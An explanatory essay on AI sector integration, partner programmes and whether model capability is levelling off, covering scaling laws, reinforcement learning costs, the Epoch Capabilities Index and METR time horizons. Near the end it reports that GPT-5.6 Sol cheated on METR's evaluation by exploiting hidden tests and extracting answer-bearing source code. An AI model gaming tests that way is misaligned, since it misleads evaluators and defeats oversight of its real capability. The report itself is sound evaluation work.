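# Sector integrations, partner programmes and the claim that AI capability is levelling off

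## Three claims about where AI value comes from

Sector integration means connecting a general-purpose AI model to the data, software and procedures of one industry, such as health care, banking or law. OpenAI, Anthropic and other model developers do part of this work with their own engineers. They also recruit consultancies and software firms to do it through partner programmes. Many executives, investors and researchers expect integration to produce most of the value from AI in the coming years, and a common reason they give is that the models will soon improve more slowly.

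That view runs together three claims:

1. Models will improve more slowly than they have so far.
2. Integration, and no longer capability, limits the value that people and organisations get from AI.
3. Partner programmes are the main way to supply the integration.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. Test scores are evidence about the first claim, workplace studies about the second, and contracts and staffing about the third.

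### A hospital's notes software

A hospital might want software to write up its consultations. The *model* is the central program in that software. A developer has trained it on large amounts of text, and it turns the transcript of a consultation into a draft note. *Capability* is what a model can do on a task when it has suitable instructions and tools. A *plateau* would be a lasting, marked fall in the rate at which the best models' capability improves.

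The model is of little use on a ward by itself. Somebody has to get the recording out of the consulting room, fetch the patient's medication list from the records system, put the draft into the right field of the right record, and make sure a doctor reads and signs it. *Integration* covers all of these steps, so it includes the sign-off rule as well as the code.

The hospital may later want an *agent*, a model that software runs in a loop so that it chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. An agent could look up the patient's last blood test, find that it is eight months old and prepare an order for a new one. It needs wider access to the hospital's systems than the note-writer does, and tighter controls. A hospital without the staff to set this up might hire a consultancy that the model's developer has trained and certified. A *partner programme* is the developer's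 scheme for training, ranking, supporting or paying such firms.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

The usual reference for the distance between a capable model and a changed hospital is the work of two computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, and they expect the transformation to take decades. They divide the path into stages:

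- *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do.
- *Innovation* is the development of products and applications that people and businesses can use.
- *Diffusion* is the social process through which use spreads. It may require firms to reorganise and societies to change their norms and laws. The essay keeps the word *adoption* for the decision of a single person, team or firm to use a technology.

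A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with an example from law. The next version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

Narayanan sometimes counts four stages, as in a conversation that O'Reilly published, by splitting diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation. In a set of slides that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, he pairs each stage with a measure. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, measure methods. Uplift studies, which test whether professionals work better with a product than without it, measure products. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure adaptation. People often treat a measurement of one stage as evidence about another. For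 example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. Kapoor and Narayanan regard this as weak evidence about its ability to practise law, because the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge and largely leaves out the skills that are harder to test.

Each stage also has its own limits on speed. In medicine the main one is safety. Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody knows before the diagnosis in live use. Outside medicine, Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise tacit knowledge. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so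 each sector, and sometimes each organisation, needs its own trial and error before a product works there.

Their main historical case, drawn from the economist Paul A. David, is the electrification of factories. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in the productivity statistics, and factory owners who installed it saw little gain in efficiency. The gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good example but wants equal weight given to two others: the productivity boom after the Second World War, which radical new technology did not drive, and the information technology boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which faded disappointingly early. Considered with those cases, electrification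 is good evidence that a long delay can happen, but poor evidence of how long AI's delay will be or how large the eventual gain will be.

Figures on the use of AI are easy to misread for the same reason. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it seldom, and according to the essay, the total was between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Those numbers are two years old and are weak evidence of adoption in late 2026, but the gap between having tried a tool and working with it is still worth checking in any newer survey. Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives an example similar to the hospital above. The American Medical Association reported that a majority of doctors were using AI, but the count included the transcription of dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot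 for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

### Why one release should not move the reader much

Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that some of the new readers had come because the model disappointed them, and warned in the guide that these readers might have misunderstood the thesis. The framework predicts slow change "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough is a reason to accept or reject it.

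A new model belongs to the invention stage, while the limits Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind arise at later stages, in hospitals' record systems, approval rules and habits. A release is evidence on the first claim, but only one data point in a long series.

GPT-5 shows that an AI capability can be on sale for months before a change in the product leads many people to benefit from it. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. GPT-5 came with a switch that chose the kind of model automatically, and according to the guide, use of the thinking models rose dramatically.

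The guide acknowledges that its thesis may be entirely wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve their own design. But it argues that self-improvement probably wouldn't remove the obstacles, since most of them lie outside the AI system and better engineering inside it doesn't affect them.

### Who holds which claim

OpenAI holds the second claim and denies the first. In *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026), it uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. In a report also from January 2026, OpenAI wrote that progress "does not appear to be slowing". By then, executives at OpenAI and Microsoft were making the same diagnosis in public, as The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* describes. Suppliers have an interest in this diagnosis because it attributes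 the shortfall to customers' habits and implies that they should use the product more. The report's evidence also falls short of the claim. OpenAI found that a typical power user draws on seven times as much "thinking capabilities" as a typical user, but it measured this by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working towards an answer. This count measures computing effort and doesn't show how much either user benefited.

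Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no product to sell, make a version of the second claim but are less optimistic. They conclude that the bottlenecks are laws, institutions and ways of working, and that nobody knows how to reform some of these quickly.

The researcher Ege Erdil comes close to making the first claim. He argues that transformative AI capabilities are several decades away, a case that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. This is not quite a forecast of a slowdown, since steady progress could also take decades if those capabilities are far enough off.

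People tend to assume the third claim more than argue for it. Maggie Hott, who works on sales strategy at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that most organisations "don't have a model problem" and instead "have a people problem", meaning too few people who can help others use AI. The State of AI's *Inside OpenAI, the Message Is Clear* (2026) cited the billions that OpenAI and Anthropic had just put into deployment arms as proof that she was right. The spending does suggest that both companies think people skilled at deploying AI are scarce. It is weaker support for partner programmes, because the developers run these deployment arms themselves. OpenAI's forward-deployed engineers, who work inside customers' organisations, have worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides. If that approach spreads, the second claim could be right even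 if the third is wrong.

| Claim | A case where it holds and the other two fail | Who holds it, or comes near |
|---|---|---|
| Models will improve more slowly | Progress levels off. The hospital already uses current models to the full, with its own staff, and only a better model would help it further. | Erdil comes near |
| Integration limits value | Models keep improving fast. The records system and the sign-off rules hold back the gains, and the hospital's own staff do the connecting. | OpenAI; Narayanan and Kapoor |
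| Partner programmes are the main supply of integration | Models keep improving fast, and the hospital is waiting for a more accurate one. When it comes, a certified consultancy installs it in a week. | Hott, in The State of AI, comes near |

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a similar separation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Their chart plots how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society against how seriously that person takes the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. They want people to take both seriously. In their reading, many chief executives of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second, for example when they predict that a century of progress will fit into a few years.

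The claims are logically independent, but a change in one can make another more or less likely. A better model may reduce the work of integration. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that language models have made it fairly trivial to build a translation application, which once took a lot of work. OpenAI argues more broadly that rising capability makes more projects practical for customers, such as fixing a process that used to need too much specialist time. If a future model could work out the hospital's undocumented database and write the connecting code itself, the second claim would weaken with each release. The essay argues that this has not been the pattern where errors are costly and real conditions are hard to simulate. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how fast each round of testing could grow. Even social media feeds, which run on increasingly general models,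 still need something like a million lines of other code around them. It is unclear how much coding agents have changed that last figure since April 2025, and the second claim partly depends on the answer.

### Three meanings of value

"Value" in the second claim can mean three things, and the evidence for each is separate.

The first is benefit to the user. A doctor who spends forty minutes less on notes each evening benefits, whether or not the gain appears in the hospital's accounts. The study behind the work-hours figure above estimated this kind of benefit as a rise in American labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

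The second is the profit of the firm that adopts the technology. The forty minutes become profit only if the hospital sees more patients, spends less on typing or loses fewer doctors. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, in which 37% said that AI contributed to their operating profit. The figure is self-reported and does not show how much AI contributed. Competition can also cancel out the gain. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in legal services and scientific research, higher productivity tends to feed an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft twice as many motions, neither client is better off.

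The third is the supplier's revenue. It can rise without the other two, as when a hospital pays for licences that its doctors ignore. It can also lag far behind them. The analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, puts ChatGPT's audience at 800 to 900 million people a week, of whom only 5% pay. He calculates from OpenAI's figures that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. A non-paying user who gets a letter translated benefits but brings in at most some advertising income. OpenAI says that subscriptions and usage-based prices let customers spend more as they find more value. But under usage-based prices, an agent that retries a failed task ten times earns the supplier more than one that succeeds at the first attempt.

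## Why growth in model capability might slow

Most reasons for expecting AI models to improve more slowly concern the resources needed to train them. Developers achieved past gains by multiplying the computation, text and money that go into each model, and they cannot keep multiplying all three. But two prominent researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun, think current training methods lack something that more spending will not supply.

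### The price of better prediction

Developers start with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The *loss* measures how poor its predictions are, so a lower loss is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

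L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

- *L* is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- *N* is the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- *E*, fitted at 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- *A* and *B*, fitted at 406.4 and 410.7, set the size of the two fractions. The fraction with N is the loss that comes from too small a model, and the fraction with D is the loss that comes from too little training text.
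- The exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, determine how quickly each fraction shrinks as N or D grows.

More compute can shrink the fractions but not E. Halving the fraction with N requires about 7.7 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.34)), and halving the fraction with D requires about 11.9 times as much text (2^(1/0.28)). Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so halving both fractions requires about 91 times the compute.

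The same paper introduced a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Halving both fractions would take about 540 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, and would lower the loss to 1.81. Using 91 times the compute therefore lowers the loss by 0.12, or about 6%, and the next 91-fold increase lowers it by half that amount.

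The exact multiple isn't reliable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published formula fits a reconstruction of the original data poorly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same kind of formula to another collection of web text and got exponents of about 0.35 for both fractions, which would cut the 91 to about 51. The largest model behind the original formula had only about 16 billion parameters. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave a much higher figure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that each halving of the error takes a million times the compute. He was using a curve without a floor and halving the entire loss, whereas the 91 refers only to the part above 1.69. In all of these versions, equal gains require ever larger amounts of compute.

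The weakest step in the argument is from loss to capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model began to resolve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). These scores come from OpenAI's internal code and can't be compared with the 1.69 above. But the score fell by less than a quarter as OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to research mathematics, and Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Some of the gain in ability also came from training that doesn't affect this score. The formula estimates the resources needed for better prediction, but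 nobody has a comparable formula for new abilities.

### Text, chips and money

Human-written text is the hardest input to increase by spending more money. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated by one method that the efficient amount of text for a model with 10 trillion parameters is 292 trillion tokens, about 200 times what Chinchilla used, and by another that it is over 1,400 trillion. DeepMind had already trained Chinchilla on its copy of Wikipedia more than three times over.

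One reply is *synthetic data*, text that a model writes for use in training. Developers already train small models on the written reasoning of large ones, which makes an existing level of capability much cheaper. This practice is weaker evidence that synthetic text can improve the best model, because the small model is copying an existing one.

Chips and money limit how much compute pretraining can use, though the limit changes each year. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 broke this pattern, using less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year. A run that kept to the pattern would have used around half of them for three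 months, while customers and experiments needed them too. He thought a hundredfold jump every two years was unrealistic, because computing capacity would have to grow tenfold a year. He thought a jump every three years might be feasible, with capacity growing about fivefold a year, in which case growth in pretraining compute would slow but not stop.

OpenAI's loss figures fit a pause of this kind. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar scores, and that scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on little data. If the curve is right, pretraining at OpenAI stalled, and the models improved in other ways until pretraining recovered.

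Better methods can also substitute for more inputs, as Chinchilla did. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. By the formula, Gopher's shortage of text added nearly five times as much to its loss as its limited size did. Chinchilla used the same compute on a model a quarter of the size with over four times the text, and beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that this rebalancing was equivalent to using 1.75 to 4 times the compute, with the larger benefit for larger models. A developer can make that gain only once, though, and needs another idea for the next one. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026 and that the company attributes most of the fall to long-term research and investment in compute, but the public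 figures do not separate the effect of research from that of compute.

### Ord on reinforcement learning and longer thinking

While pretraining was stalled, developers found gains in *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts problems that a computer can mark, such as sums or code that has to pass a test, and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. This method needs no new human text, so it is another way around the data limit. It also teaches the model to use long chains of reasoning well, but these make *inference*, the running of a finished model, more expensive.

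Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) argues that improving models through either inference or reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and that the period when gains took little compute is nearly over. The main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. With 100 times as much inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

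The low return on reinforcement learning mattered little at first, because developers spent so little on it. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times as much raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, a further tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, this would require five new data centres for every chip in the existing one, and five years of the world's electricity. He expected "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before the method became too expensive.

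That would leave longer inference, which customers or suppliers pay for every time a model is used. In one of Ord's examples, a reasoning model produced about 30 times as many tokens as the model it probably came from. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* attributes more than two thirds of reasoning models' improvement to longer thinking, and argues that developers can't repeat that step until manufacturers make many more chips.

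Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. At a tenfold yearly fall, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real work, which would make the fall look faster than it is.

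Its other reply is that Ord's 10,000 comes from a few points on two charts, and that better training methods can change the slope. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same increase in compute. Doubling the slope in Ord's charts would reduce his 10,000 to 100. This seems a serious weakness in his figure. It seems less serious for his point about starting from a small base, which is arithmetic and holds for any slope.

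Ord updated his view in February 2026, in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). He expected a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thinks added compute will become about half as important in driving AI progress. This is a weaker claim than saying that progress will plateau. If added compute had supplied two thirds of past progress, for instance, halving its contribution would slow overall progress by a third. He also allows that a new way to use compute could arrive in time, as reinforcement learning did.

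He argues that reinforcement learning works only where somebody can check the answers and cares enough to set up the training, which may be his most useful point for anyone buying AI. Mathematics suits it well because software can verify a proof. In late November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A hospital's consultation notes have no equivalent set of correct answers, so capability could improve quickly in mathematics and code but slowly in hospital work.

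### Sutskever on research

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview that 2020 to 2025 was an "age of scaling" and that an age of research had begun. He said companies had all relied on more data and more compute because this worked so dependably, but data is finite and larger clusters no longer guarantee a large improvement in quality (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*).

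He thinks the underlying fault is that models generalise poorly. A model can do very well on a hard benchmark but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspects that researchers cause some of this by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks. A teenager, by contrast, learns to drive in about ten hours, although this comparison slightly overstates how fast people learn, because the teenager has already had some sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving.

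In July 2026 Sutskever said that his company had research worth scaling up, so he is not a critic of scale in general. He thinks a developer needs the right idea before it needs a large computer. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia should multiply the company's training capacity by ten. The company has no product and has given no public demonstration, so outsiders can't judge its idea.

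His argument implies that progress will be less predictable, not necessarily slower. Ideas may also come faster if AI systems help find them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted a public statement from July 2026 that said the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The chief executive of Safe Superintelligence was one of the signatories.

### LeCun and the compounding of errors

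LeCun, who left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. In an April 2026 talk, he argued for *world models*, which learn from video, audio and other sensor data to predict the results of actions, and can use those predictions to plan (Brown University, 2026). That summer, he called language models "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as industrial sensor data, and cited the absence of domestic robots as evidence (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026).

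LeCun acknowledged in the same talk that language models can pass the bar exam and write code. His claim is therefore compatible with years of rapid improvement in work with text and code, which is most of what companies buy models for. The claim matters more for factories and warehouses. As for a general slowdown, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence in July 2026 that scaling would soon stop working. Investors have given AMI Labs over $1 billion, but by LeCun's own count they have put hundreds of billions into the approach he rejects, so their investments don't show which side is right.

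Another common doubt about language models is that their errors compound over a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from assumptions like those LeCun made in 2023 and turn the point around. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

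H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. A short test would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, which could look like capability levelling off, even though the model can complete tasks ten times as long.

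The formula does not guarantee that such gains will continue. Going from 99% to 99.9% means removing nine errors out of ten, and the next tenfold gain in length requires removing nine out of ten of those that remain. If some errors cannot be removed, the length stops growing. One success in two is also a low standard for a hospital. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step can handle tasks of only about 10 steps if it has to complete them 99% of the time.

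The assumptions are that accuracy stays constant, that each error is independent of the others, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions by giving models a list of words, each with a number attached, then naming one word per turn and asking for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. But the accuracy of even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new ones. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns but were no less prone to this effect.

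Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 in its thinking mode managed over 2,100 steps in a single turn. So the formula can overestimate models that build on their own mistakes and underestimate models that catch them. Avoiding the problem takes extra reasoning at every step, and Ord worries about the cost of that reasoning.

### What each argument predicts

Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, whereas Pachocki warned in November 2026 that a rapid series of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Pachocki had earlier described recent progress as "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*.

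Rapid progress in 2026 is only weak evidence against Ord's view, because he expected little slowing that year. He also warned that scores may keep rising because developers spend more on each attempt, so a fair test of his view has to track the cost per task as well as the score. Sutskever's date below is based on his forecast of 5 to 20 years, reported in *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on AI's future* (Stephen's Lighthouse, 2025).

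| Argument | Prediction | When | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | Each halving of the reducible loss takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute | No date | A developer publishes loss and compute figures that show a much cheaper halving |
| Chip supply (You) | Hundredfold jumps in pretraining compute come about every three years at best | From 2025 | Two such jumps within four years |
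| Costly reinforcement learning and inference (Ord) | Appreciable slowing, after another jump or two in reasoning | From 2027 | Progress keeps its pace through 2028 without a steep rise in cost per task |
| Research over scale (Sutskever) | AI that learns as well as a superhuman student, by way of new ideas | 2030 to 2045 | Larger versions of current models learn new jobs as quickly as people do |
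| Wrong route (LeCun) | Language models do not reach human-level intelligence | No date | A system built mainly on a language model runs a household robot reliably |
| Step accuracy (Sinha and colleagues) | Tasks keep getting longer while scores on short tests flatten | No date | Error rates per step keep falling but tasks stop getting longer |
| Faster pretraining (Pachocki) | A burst of fundamental advances, and new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 | As soon as 2027 | OpenAI's models reach that range and gain no important new ability |

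## What measurements of capability show up to late 2026

Commentators have announced a slowdown in AI at least three times since early 2024, and each time the best models kept improving over the following year. The two measures with the longest records show no plateau up to late 2026. They are an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests and a measure of task length from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Records of daily work inside OpenAI and Google look much less impressive because agents there still fail too often on short tasks.

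### Three announcements of a slowdown

In April 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in his newsletter that language models were reaching diminishing returns. GPT-4 was a year old, and rival developers had matched it, but no model had clearly surpassed it. In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker whether AI might not get much better.

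METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's results for programming tasks. GPT-4 could finish tasks of about four minutes. OpenAI's o1, released eight months after Marcus's article, reached 40 minutes. GPT-5, released nine months after The Information's report, reached three hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after Newport's article, reached 12 hours.

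Scores on mathematics problems rose even faster after the second announcement. When Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath problems in November 2024, the best model solved about 2% of them. A little over a month later, OpenAI said its o3 model had solved 25%. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* describes this jump. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that AI had "hit a wall, and smashed it through". But the 25% was OpenAI's own figure, and when Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%.

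The first two announcements were partly right, since pretraining at OpenAI does seem to have stalled in those years. But anyone who concluded that the models would stop improving overlooked reinforcement learning and longer thinking. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that rests on one stalled input or one disappointing release. It is weaker evidence about the next forecast, since developers may not find another way around the problem.

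### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by putting many tests on one scale. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's capability C, the test's difficulty D and a number a for how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

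It then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 88%, and one 30 points above scores 99.8%. Another 10 points would barely change the score on that test but would still raise scores on harder ones. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

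Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's in-house version of the index, the rise is 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenAI warns that its models score higher on its own version than on Epoch AI's. The 2.4-point difference is therefore poor evidence of a speed-up, but a plateau should have lowered both rates.

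Nobody knows whether going from 140 to 150 on Epoch AI's index is as large a step as going from 150 to 160. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem. Unlike a degree Celsius, a point on a benchmark or an index doesn't represent a fixed amount. The technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five points on the index correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's task length. By that rule, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months. The same progress appears as a straight line on Epoch AI's chart and as exponential growth on METR's, so we can learn little from the shape of a curve alone. A change in its slope is more informative, particularly when it appears on both charts.

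Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, the fields that suit reinforcement learning best. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine learning test without external tools, but it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

The largest claimed acceleration is at Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks before publishing their findings on 5 November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes their finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers judged overall that the pace had doubled, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or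 3. They attribute most of the gain to AI models that help with the research and are confident it didn't come from faster growth in training compute.

That finding is hard for outsiders to check. It depends on unreleased models, and thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish called the material proprietary and said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model told METR it made them about 12 times as productive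 on average. Progress only doubled, so either the staff overestimate the help or most of it goes into work that doesn't limit progress. Still, even at the bottom of METR's range, improvement at Anthropic has sped up rather than levelled off.

### METR's time horizon

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed the *time horizon* as a way to express a model's capability in human terms. They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. They then gave the tasks to models. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a person takes:

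P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

- *P* is the chance that the model completes the task.
- *t* is the time a skilled person takes.
- *h* is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a chance of one half.
- *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A three-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on the kind of task METR uses, when the task takes a person three hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for three hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in an afternoon.

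The time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those figures put b at about 0.6, a very flat curve. A user who wants an 80% success rate instead of 50% has to choose tasks less than a tenth as long.

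Measurements of the newest models are also very uncertain. Lee points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5's estimate six months earlier was three hours, so 12 hours implies a doubling every three months. The bottom of the interval would imply a doubling every eight months, slower than the previous pace, and the top would imply one about every six weeks. Lee concluded in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration might be an artefact.

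METR has too few hard tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that the model completes. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite were meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model in that range, with a horizon of "at least" 16 hours.

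METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR (2026) found that the model had packaged exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and on another task had extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated those attempts, and METR considered neither a reliable measure. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post about the evaluation.

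On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a larger suite with longer, more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. METR estimated how long people would need for the added tasks, so the top of the new scale is less reliable than the part based on timed attempts.

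Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks we can learn almost nothing of substance from the measure. He objects, among other things, that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were slow, every horizon is too long by a similar factor, so the rate of growth would hardly change. His complaint about the tasks is more serious for the plateau question. As METR acknowledges, a computer can score all of them, none involve other agents, and few penalise mistakes or limit resources. A model could therefore improve rapidly on such tasks but slowly at an ordinary job.

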